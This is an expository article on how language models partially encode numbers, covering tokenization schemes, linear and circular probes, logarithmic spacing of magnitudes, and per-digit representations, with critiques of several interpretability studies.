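# Partial number encoding in language models: size, digits and remainders

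## What it means to encode only part of a number

A language model encodes a number partially when its internal state carries some facts about the number, such as its rough size or last digit, but not the whole number. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and it handles numbers with the same machinery as words. When it reads "375 people came", it turns the digits into long lists of values, and researchers can test how much information about 375 those lists contain. Partial encoding matters for arithmetic because a model can only add or compare what its states carry. Most of the experiments used open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters (the values learned in training), since outsiders cannot inspect the states of closed models.

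### From digits to hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer that reads single digits splits 4521 into the four tokens 4, 5, 2 and 1. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has one token for every number from 0 to 999 and groups digits in threes from the left, so 4521 becomes 452 and 1. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, checked this rule on Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer splits 1234567890 into 123, 456, 789 and 0.

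Older tokenizers had no rule for numbers. They used byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer had a token for nearly every multiple of 10 below 1,000, but that the other numbers without their own token followed no clear pattern. Developers then introduced rules for numbers, but different developers chose different rules. The table below draws on Singh and Strouse, on a more recent list in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) and, for Gemma 2, on *Modular Arithmetic* (2025).

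| Scheme | 4521 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 4, 5, 2, 1 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen |
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | 452, 1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OpenAI's open GPT models |
| Byte pair encoding with no rule for numbers | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-3, GPT-J, the first OLMo |

When digits are grouped from the left, the token 452 stands for 452 when it is the whole number, for 4,520 in 4521 and for 45,200 in 45210. Since these models process text from left to right, their state at 452 cannot yet reflect which value the token has. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas, which force the groups to start from the right, raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about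 as well as commas for GPT-3.5, so the grouping seems to explain the improvement.

How a model tokenizes numbers also changes what it has to compute. *Modular Arithmetic* gives the example of 347. A model that writes 347 as one token must compute the whole answer in a single pass, while a model that writes one digit at a time, like Gemma 2, needs only the next digit and can leave the rest to later passes.

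Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector (a list of values, often thousands long) that the model learned in training. Before training, 153 and 154 are just two vocabulary entries, and the model has to learn any relation between them from its training text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, an operation that copies in information from earlier positions. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and uses one token per digit, so 4521 produces 4 × 32 = 128 hidden states, and a claim that the model encodes 4521 needs to specify which of them it refers to.

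### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the state by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and saved the states at every layer. They fitted linear probes to 80% of the examples and split the rest between validation and testing. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number, because raw values over so wide a range make the fit unstable. Other probes choose among categories, such as odd and even. Researchers can also use probes to study properties unrelated to numbers. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) applies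 them to the sounds of words. In each case, a probe that beats chance suggests that the state carries information about the property.

Probing can show that a model represents information about a number, but not that the model uses it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) list this among their study's limitations in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change a hidden state in the middle of a run and see whether the output changes as predicted.

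Mistral 7B outputs 6912 for 5678 + 1234. Zhu and colleagues ran the model again with 9999 in place of 5678, then copied the layer 8 hidden state at the second digit from that run into the original one. The output became 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Copying the state at the third digit instead gave 6932, which is 5698 + 1234. The state at each digit's position therefore feeds into the sum, and in these cases it contributes only that digit.

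### The kinds of partial code

A partial code is a representation from which some properties of a number can be recovered, but not the number itself. The following are possible partial codes for 375:

The order of magnitude is the largest power of ten at or below the number. For 375 it is 100, which means the number has three digits. The log-magnitude, the logarithm of the number, is a finer measure of size that rises smoothly instead of in jumps. The leading digit, the first non-zero one, is 3. Together with the order of magnitude, it places the number between 300 and 399.

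A remainder is what is left after division by a fixed number. Dividing 375 by 10 leaves 5, its last digit, and dividing it by 2 leaves 1, so it is odd. A remainder doesn't indicate a number's overall size, since 5 and 995 also leave 5 when divided by 10. Models seem to encode some remainders more readily than others. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes recover remainders by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

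A state might also encode only some of the decimal places, such as the hundreds and units but not the tens. For 375, that leaves 3_5, which could be any of the ten numbers 305, 315, ..., 395. The hundreds digit of 375 is also its leading digit, but 42 has a leading digit of 4 and a hundreds digit of 0.

These codes differ a good deal in how much they convey, and bits put them on one scale. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose that every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. A property sorts the thousand numbers into groups, and if a group holds a share p of them, learning that the number belongs to it yields log₂(1/p) bits. The average over all groups, each weighted by its share, is the information in the property:

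H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

With groups of equal size this reduces to the logarithm of the number of groups: log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits for the whole number, log₂ 10 = 3.32 for the last digit, log₂ 2 = 1 for parity. The digit count takes more work, because 900 of the numbers have three digits, 90 have two and 10 have one (counting 0 as a one-digit number):

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.09 × 3.474 + 0.01 × 6.644 = 0.52 bits

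For the leading digit, each of 1 to 9 covers 111 numbers (for 3 these are 3 itself, 30 to 39 and 300 to 399), and 0 forms a group of its own:

9 × 0.111 × 3.171 + 0.001 × 9.966 = 3.18 bits

| Property | Value for 375 | Groups among 0 to 999 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | 375 | 1,000 groups of 1 | 9.97 |
| Hundreds and units digits | 3 and 5 | 100 groups of 10 | 6.64 |
| Last digit (remainder by 10) | 5 | 10 groups of 100 | 3.32 |
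| Leading digit | 3 | 9 groups of 111, one of 1 | 3.18 |
| Remainder by 5 | 0 | 5 groups of 200 | 2.32 |
| Parity (remainder by 2) | odd | 2 groups of 500 | 1.00 |
| Digit count | three | 900, 90 and 10 | 0.52 |

The entries can be added only when the properties are independent. Parity adds no information once the last digit is known, because a number that ends in 5, for example, is odd. Parity and the remainder by 5 are independent, and together they determine the last digit exactly, so their entries add up to the entry for the last digit (1 + 2.32 = 3.32 bits).

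The digit count carries little information here because of the range. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of two to ten digits, with equally many of each length, and for those the digit count carries log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that recovered only the length would explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. A high correlation with log-magnitude is therefore compatible with a code that holds only a small part of the number, so it makes sense to test size and detail separately, as *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) does for numbers that a model is about to write. Numbers in ordinary text are not evenly spread either. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that many are rare in training data while others are over-represented. The bit counts are useful for comparing codes, but they are not measurements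 of any model.

### Omission, noise and misreading

The linear probes of Zhu and colleagues tracked the size of numbers closely, but at every layer they came within 1% of the true value in fewer than half of the cases. The state may omit part of the number, hold all of it blurred by noise, or hold it precisely in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and this score alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. To test for a non-linear code, the researchers also trained small two-layer neural networks as probes. These showed no clear advantage over the linear probes, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode the value of a number linearly, or nearly so. This is evidence against a non-linear code, but only against one that such a network could have learned to read from the same examples.

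A state omits part of a number when different numbers produce the same state, or states that no regular rule can distinguish. If a state encoded only the last digit, for example, even a better probe could not distinguish 375 from 905. Different numbers hardly ever produce exactly the same state. Llama 3 gives 375 its own token and so its own embedding, and a lookup table of a thousand embeddings would identify every number without error. But such a table would show only that the vectors differ. Researchers want a rule that they can fit on some numbers and apply to others, so an encoding counts as partial if no such rule can recover the whole number from it.

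In a noisy code, by contrast, every part of the number has some effect on the state, but other influences blur it. The noise comes from the surrounding words and whatever else the state carries, rather than from chance, since a model normally computes the same state each time it gets the same text. Yuchi and colleagues found such a code for size in Mistral 7B. On numbers in scientific papers, their best linear probe had a median relative error (the size of the error divided by the correct value) of 19.06%. An error of that size would turn 375 into about 304 or 446. On artificial prompts with a fixed wording, the error was only 2.3%, or about 9 either way for 375. Some of the 19% may not come from noise in the code. Numbers in papers play many roles, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may represent them in different subspaces (separate sets of directions within the hidden state),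 which a single linear probe cannot cover.

Number embeddings looked imprecise in earlier work largely because linear probes were poorly suited to reading them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. They compared linear probes with one built from sine and cosine waves, because number embeddings tend to show wave-like patterns, and tested each probe on numbers not used in its training. The wave-based probe identified the exact number almost every time in nearly all of the models, which showed that their embeddings contained the information linear probes had missed.

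One exception is OLMo 2 32B, where the wave-based probe also did badly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong when both numbers were below 500. A model that adds this well must have the numbers available, so it probably stores them in a form that none of the probes fits. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats probe accuracy as a lower bound on the information a state holds. With suitable controls, a high score on unseen numbers is good evidence that the information is present, but a low score may reflect the probe's limits rather than missing information.

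### Information at other positions

One hidden state may lack part of a number that the model encodes in another. When Llama 3 reads 4521 as the tokens 452 and 1, the state at 452 lacks the final digit because information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The state at 1 can draw on both tokens through attention. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) therefore probe the last token of a number. They leave the first few layers out of their averages because a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a number.

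A model does not have to gather a whole number in one place, however. In Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues found that the state at the 3 in 1234 encodes 123, the number so far. When they replaced that state with one from a run on 9999, the sum changed as though the input had been 1294, not 9994. The model used only the tens digit from that position and presumably took the other digits from their own tokens. The number's value could also be read from the states at the words after it, but replacing those states had almost no effect on the answer.

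Some larger models show something similar when they count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on counting the items in a list. In three of them, shifting the count information at the items' positions, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift, while edits at the final token moved it little. The other three models did not respond to the edits. In the three that did, the count builds up across the items and reaches the final token only in later layers, so a probe on that token's early layers could miss a count that the model can still use.

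## How models represent the approximate size of a number

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues showed that probes can extract numerical information from word embeddings. In *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially* (January 2024), Zhu, Dai and Sui applied linear probes to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The probes recovered a number's rough size at every layer but its exact value in fewer than 5% of cases. This was the first version of a study that Zhu and colleagues published a year later as *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. Much of the later work on size is about how precisely models encode it, how the encoding spaces numbers, and whether it represents more than a count of digits.

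### Probing for log-magnitude

Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 addition questions for each length from two to ten digits, and gave both numbers in a question the same length. Their probe for each layer has the form

log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

where x is the number, h the hidden state, w the learned weights and b a constant. They used ridge regression, which looks for weights that keep the squared errors small but adds a penalty for large weights, so that the probe does not fit quirks of the training examples.

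An increase of one unit on the base-2 logarithmic scale doubles the number. The number 570 is 9.15 on this scale, and a prediction of 9.20 corresponds to 588, which is 3% too high. An error of 0.05 is roughly the same percentage error for every number, whether it has two digits or ten. With raw values, a 1% error on a ten-digit number would be larger than any possible error on a two-digit one.

The exact test was too strict for the probes to pass on long numbers, because a prediction must have an error of less than one part in a billion to round to the right ten-digit number. But a number near 50 needs an accuracy of only 1%, and a ninth of the numbers had two digits. If the probes had recovered only those, they would have scored 11%. They scored below 5%, so they must have missed more than half of the two-digit numbers too. The later version of the study allows a 1% margin for numbers of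 any length.

Precision also changed from layer to layer. At layer 2 the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each digit count, as if the state held little more than that count. At layer 10 they were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its token count (Llama 2 has one token per digit), then refines the estimate, but loses some precision by the last layers. The larger model encoded the numbers no better than the smaller one.

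Yuchi and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to numbers in two notations. They used 11,200 questions about which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. One number in each pair is in scientific notation, and the numbers have two to nine digits. The researchers took the state at the last token of each number, fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a validation set. In Mistral 7B, a single probe fitted to both notations accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithm (an R² above 0.998), although a probe fitted to one notation did much worse on the other. The researchers also ran the model on scientific papers of up to 30,000 tokens and probed the numbers in the text, where the R² was only 0.51.

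They report the typical error as a median relative error of 2^m − 1, where m is the median distance between the predicted and true base-2 logarithms. For 570, the 2.3% error on the questions means a typical prediction would be about 583 or 557. With the 19.06% error on the papers, it would be about 679 (570 × 1.1906) or 479 (570 ÷ 1.1906).

For papers, the median error of 19% and the R² of 0.51 are consistent only if the errors are very uneven. If the errors followed a bell curve, these results would imply that the numbers in the papers typically lay within a factor of about 1.4 of their average. Papers contain probabilities, measurements and physical constants, so their numbers must vary far more than that. Presumably the probe estimates most of the numbers fairly well and is wrong by a large factor on a minority.

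### What a high R² leaves out

R² compares the errors of a probe with the spread of the numbers in the test:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of log x)

If the numbers span a wide enough range, R² stays close to 1 even when the errors are large. For example, numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 have base-10 logarithms that fill an interval of length 3. The variance of an even spread over an interval of length L is L²/12, which here is 0.75. An R² of 0.998 therefore leaves an error variance of 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.0015. The square root of this, 0.039, is the typical error in the logarithm. Since 10^0.039 is about 1.09, the typical error in the number itself is about 9%.

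For 570, an error of 9% either way covers the range from about 521 to 623. That range holds about a hundred whole numbers, and every last digit and every tens digit occurs in it about ten times. A probe can therefore reach an R² of 0.998 with no information about either of those digits. Over the eight orders of magnitude in the questions of Yuchi and colleagues, the same R² would allow an error three times as large:

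| R² | Typical error over three orders of magnitude | Typical error over eight orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.998 | 9% | 27% |
| 0.9999 | 2% | 5% |

A prediction must be within 0.5, or 0.09%, of 570 to identify it to the nearest whole number. For numbers spanning three orders of magnitude, a typical error of 0.09% corresponds to an R² of about 0.9999998.

The median error is easier to translate into digits. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, as they probably are in the questions of Yuchi and colleagues, a probe that used only the length and guessed the same middle value for every number of that length would have a median error of about 58%. Adding the first digit would reduce the error to about 4.5%, and adding the first two digits would reduce it to about 0.4%. Yuchi and colleagues measured 2.3%, so on these fixed prompts a linear probe can read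 the size of a number from Mistral 7B somewhat more precisely than its length and first digit would allow, but less precisely than its length and first two digits would.

### Linear and logarithmic spacing

A probe for log-magnitude shows that the hidden state changes with the logarithm of the number along at least one direction, but not how far apart the states of different numbers are overall. On a linear scale, 1 and 10 would be as far apart as 991 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, 991 and 1,000 would almost coincide, while 1 and 10 would be as far apart as 100 and 1,000, because both pairs differ by a factor of ten.

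AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tried to measure the spacing without assuming a scale. They prompted six models to copy numbers. Each prompt gave three examples of the form 12=12, then a new number and an equals sign. They took the state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases where the model copied the number correctly. The numbers came in groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and further powers of ten. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the states differ most without using the numbers' values.

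Their scaling index, β, is the factor by which the distance between neighbouring groups grows from one step to the next. It is 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all steps have the same length, and 10 on a linear scale, where each step is ten times as long as the one before. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that best follows the numbers' values. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions under PCA. A correlation of 1 means the positions are in perfect order.

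| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Order with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 |

With PCA, all six models space numbers much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. In Pythia and GPT-2 Large, big numbers are even closer together than on a logarithmic scale. The value for Llama 3.1 8B is not very informative, since its numbers are barely in order along the PCA direction. PLS gives a higher β for every model, but its value for Mistral 7B is too unstable to support a conclusion (the standard deviation is 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS distorts the spacing because it fits the direction to the raw values. That seems right, but PCA is also limited,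 because its one direction captured only 31% to 60% of the variation among the states.

They also prompted two Llama models for people's birth years and for the populations of cities and countries, and analysed the models' internal state just before the answer. Only the birth years in Llama 3.1 8B were well ordered, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The evidence for logarithmic spacing therefore comes mostly from artificial prompts.

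In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the distances between a model's states more closely follow the differences between numbers or the differences between their logarithms. He placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five simple sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged each number's states over the sentences. At each layer, he compared the distances for all 325 pairs of numbers with both kinds of difference. In Llama 3 8B, at the layers with the clearest pattern, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. Logarithms fit the distances better at all 16 layers in the upper half of each main model, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They also fit better in Qwen 2.5 7B, though with lower correlations of up to 0.79 over most of those layers. Cacioli notes that a rank correlation can't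 distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that flatten out in a similar way. His interventions suggest that the layers with the clearest spacing have little influence on how the model compares numbers.

AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, and the results of Zhu and colleagues largely agree. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm, never its raw value. The word "linearly" in their title refers to the way the probe reads the state, as a weighted sum of its entries. A linear probe that predicts the logarithm well is evidence for logarithmic spacing along the direction it uses. Cacioli instead presents the two papers as a dispute, with Zhu and colleagues finding a linear code. He proposes that both are right because the spacing is logarithmic overall, but a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so linear probes still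 work. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, because their probes predicted the logarithm and covered numbers from two to ten digits, which is too wide a range to count as a short stretch.

Cacioli's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it contains errors about other work. Besides the mistake about Zhu and colleagues, he credits the paper by AlQuabeh and colleagues to two people who did not write it. He also left out two planned checks, including one on numbers written as words. But he registered his hypotheses in advance, released his code and reported the hypotheses that failed. AlQuabeh and colleagues used a different method, and their results support the general finding of logarithmic spacing. The exact correlations come only from Cacioli's study, and other groups should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on them.

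### Weber's law and the frequency of numbers

Logarithmic spacing is familiar from the psychology of perception. Weber's law, which dates from 1834, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size:

ΔS / S = k

If k is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12, but at 1,000 needs a difference of 200. A logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere produces this pattern, because the distance on it between x and x + kx is log(1 + k), whatever the value of x. Two numbers therefore become distinguishable at a fixed ratio, which makes relative error the natural way to describe a probe for log-magnitude. The law describes how precisely a scale separates numbers, so a model whose states follow it may still compare numbers differently. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3 8B followed the law when comparing numbers, but Mistral 7B did not.

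The frequency of numbers in text may explain why a model would arrive at a logarithmic scale. Suppose a system has limited room for numbers and gives each one room in proportion to its frequency. If the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, it gets room proportional to 1/n. Its position on the scale is the sum of the room given to the numbers below it. This sum grows roughly as the logarithm of n, because the integral of 1/n is the logarithm of n.

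Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, had already suggested a link of this kind. They applied PCA to the number embeddings of eight versions of ALBERT, an older family of language models, and found that larger numbers lay closer together. The words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the right order in all eight, with the smallest gap between "hundred" and "thousand". That gap would also be the smallest on a logarithmic scale, since a thousand is ten times a hundred while each later word stands for a thousand times the one before. Wennberg and Henter suggest that the cause may be Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in real data to start with small digits more often than large ones.

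To check the premise, Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large was about six times as rare, not ten times. He considers this close enough because, in the theory he uses, any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 gives an approximately logarithmic scale. But in the simple form of the argument above, a frequency proportional to n^−0.77 gives a scale proportional to n^0.23, where the step from 100 to 1,000 is 1.7 times as long as that from 10 to 100. Cacioli's own fit to the hidden states gave an exponent of about 0.01, which is practically a logarithm. The models thus compress large numbers more than their frequency alone would predict. He suggests that this is because the hidden state has to encode other information as well as numbers.

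He acknowledges that this evidence is only correlational. A proper test would be to train models on text with altered number frequencies and check whether the spacing changes.

### Size and digit count

Longer numbers are larger, so what looks like a code for size could be just a count of digits or tokens. The bands at layer 2 of Llama 2 show that such a count exists. If the numbers vary widely in length, the count alone would be enough for a high R².

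The later version of the study by Zhu and colleagues controls for this. For each question, they drew a random third number with the same number of digits as the two in the question, left it out of the prompt, and trained probes to predict it. These probes could learn only the missing number's length from the state. Their errors were consistently larger than those of the probes for the numbers in the prompt, so the states must hold more than the numbers' lengths. The median error of 2.3% in the study by Yuchi and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since a probe with access only to the length would be off by about 58%.

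The experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues is less helpful here because their groups of numbers sit at powers of ten and differ in length as well as size. They tried to separate the two using strings of random letters whose lengths matched the numbers' token counts. The main direction captured less of the variation among the letter strings (16% to 24%) than among the numbers. Yet in Pythia and Mistral 7B, the strings were ordered by length almost as consistently as the numbers were by size, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In those two models, length alone could explain much of the numbers' ordering.

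Cacioli's 26 numbers allow a more direct comparison because they include pairs such as 10 and 90, which have the same length but very different sizes, and pairs such as 9 and 10, which have different lengths but similar sizes. He estimated that log-magnitude explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distances after accounting for digit count, and that digit count explains 8% to 15% after accounting for log-magnitude. Token count cannot explain the result for Llama 3 8B, which uses a single token for every number in the set except 1,000.

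The number of digits also affects how far apart models represent numbers. In the single-author preprint *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances among the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. In all six, one-digit numbers lay further from two-digit numbers than their logarithms would predict. Whether a pair crossed this boundary explained, on average, a further 5% to 27% of the variation in distances, depending on the model. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbours, compared with about 1.05 times on a purely logarithmic scale. He found no such jump around 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

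Tokenization, the most obvious cause, doesn't fully explain why the step from 9 to 10 is so long. Gemma and Qwen, for example, use one token for 9 and two for 10. But Llama 3 uses one token for each, and in the two versions that Cacioli tested the step was still about 1.6 and 1.7 times as long as the average. Cacioli concludes that a change in the number of characters is enough. Llama 3 receives only the identity of each token, not its characters, so it must have learned the difference between one-digit and two-digit numbers from how they occur in text.

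The effect was much stronger at 100. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary raised the rank correlation by 0.16 to 0.48, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 at 10. Cacioli attributes the difference to a change in token count in all the models, but this can't be right for Llama 3, which uses one token each for 99 and 100 and still showed a gain of 0.32. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of numbers. The numbers around 100 ranged only from 70 to 130, less than a doubling, so differences in size could explain little and the boundary mattered more. A control around 150, with a similarly narrow range, gave gains of at most 0.04, so the narrow range alone doesn't explain the larger gain at 100. In these models, the states for 98 and 101 should therefore be further apart than those for 101 and 104, although the two pairs differ by almost the same ratio.

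## How models represent each digit separately

Linear probes read a number's size from a hidden state too imprecisely for exact arithmetic, yet Llama 3 8B solved all 1,000 three-digit additions in *Modular Arithmetic*. Levy and Geva started from the kind of mistakes that models make and proposed that models encode each decimal digit separately.

### Errors that affect a single digit

When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, with sums below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, and often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made enough mistakes to study only on longer sums, but its errors were also mostly multiples of 10.

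If a model added noisy values and then wrote out the result, small errors would be the most common. An error large enough to change the tens digit would leave the last digit right only by chance, about one time in ten. Errors that are exact multiples of 10 therefore suggest that the model handles the digits separately, though they don't show at which stage. A model could read all seven numbers perfectly and still get the tens digit wrong and the last digit right, because it added the wrong carry (the amount passed from one column to the next).

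In a second test, which involved no carries, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model encoded numbers by size, pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should be the easiest, because they are furthest apart. The model got 8% of those wrong, compared with 3% of pairs that differ in the tens and 6% of pairs that differ in the units. Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the digits, which is hard to reconcile with encoding by size, and the slightly higher rate for the hundreds is even harder to reconcile with it.

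### Reading a digit from an angle

Probes were used to look for digits in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model was given every number from 1 to 2,000 as a separate prompt. The probes were trained on the hidden states at the last token of 1,800 of the numbers and tested on the other 200.

Their circular probe maps a hidden state to a point in a plane and reads the digit from the point's angle. The ten digits have fixed places around a circle, 36° apart, so the place of digit t is

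circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The probe is a matrix P with two rows, which turns a hidden state h into a point P · h with two coordinates. Training looks for the P that brings these points as close as possible to the right places:

P = argmin Σ ‖P · h − circle(t)‖²

The sum runs over the training numbers, and each digit position has its own probe at each layer. To read a digit, the researchers convert the angle back:

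digit = (10 / 2π) · angle(P · h)

The tens digit of 375 is 7, which belongs at 252°, the point (−0.31, −0.95). Suppose the probe returns (−0.40, −0.85) instead. Its angle is 244.8°, and 244.8 / 36 = 6.8, which rounds to 7. Any angle between 234° and 270° would also be read as 7, regardless of the point's distance from the centre.

Levy and Geva fitted the same kind of probe to numbers written in other bases, with b places on the circle for base b. They counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. The averages below exclude the first few layers.

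| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Base 2 is at a disadvantage because the probes must get every digit right, and a number near 2,000 has eleven binary digits. Bases 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison because, like base 10, they need up to four digits. They still scored far lower than base 10. Levy and Geva do not explain the high scores for base 5. The last digit in base 5 follows directly from the last decimal digit, but the others depend on several decimal digits.

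Half of the numbers have four decimal digits, but the first is 1 in every case except 2,000, so the probes are likely to make errors only on the other three. If these errors are independent and each digit is right with probability p, then p³ = 0.91 and p is about 0.97. If the errors tend to occur on the same numbers, the accuracy for a single digit could be as low as 0.91.

In base 2000 the whole number is a single digit, so the probe has to read the value directly. It succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. But each number has only 0.18° of the circle, compared with 36° for a decimal digit, so the probe would fail even if the model had a fairly good circular code for the value. The test therefore rules out only a very precise circular code. The state still carries the whole number in parts, since the decimal digits together identify it.

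A circular probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't arrange digits in a circle, because the probe's matrix could map ten separate, unordered clusters to their places on one. PCA gives better evidence because it has no circle built in. Levy and Geva averaged Llama 3 8B's layer 5 states for 0 to 999 by tens digit, and under PCA the ten averages formed a circular pattern. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also describes digit clusters in a circular layout, which becomes clearer in deeper layers. Not every model learns this layout. *Convergent Evolution* reports that a circular probe read the last digit from the embeddings with 84% accuracy after training on nine-digit addition, but only 11%, about chance, after training on three-digit addition.

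### Editing one digit

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375, and at layer 3 moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Half a turn is five steps, so a tens digit of 7 becomes 2, and the answer should change to 325. They made the edit by removing the part of the hidden state along the probe's two directions, reversing its sign, multiplying it by 19 and adding it back. They chose the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, assuming that a stronger signal would outweigh any other code for the same number.

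Across all numbers from 0 to 999, editing the hundreds digit gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases, editing the tens digit in 10% and editing the units digit in 15%. The answer was close in about half of the cases, which seems to include answers whose edited digit was off by one. This standard is loose for the hundreds digit, since a random number below 1,000 would fall within 100 of the target up to a fifth of the time. Still, a similar edit with a linear probe for the whole value gave exactly the intended answer in under 1% of cases.

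The circles therefore influence the answer, but even a very strong edit usually fails to produce the exact digit intended. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also encode the number in other ways, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3. The task only required the model to repeat a number, so the results provide little evidence about how it adds.

### Noise and competing codes

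Levy and Geva argue that a model would store digits rather than a value because digits tolerate noise better. If a model stores 120 as a value, a 1% error turns it into 121, but a 1% error in each digit changes none of them. Representing digits on a circle increases this advantage. A digit is still read correctly with an error of up to 18°, or 5% of a full turn, while a value between 0 and 999 has to be accurate to within 0.05% of the range. The drawback is that a wrong digit can cause a large error, as in the answer 633 for 833.

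The argument seems sound, but it doesn't explain why models use base 10. In base 2, the two digits would be half a turn apart, so a digit could still be read correctly despite an error of almost 90°. Levy and Geva presume that models use base 10 because their training text does, but they tested neither that idea nor the argument itself.

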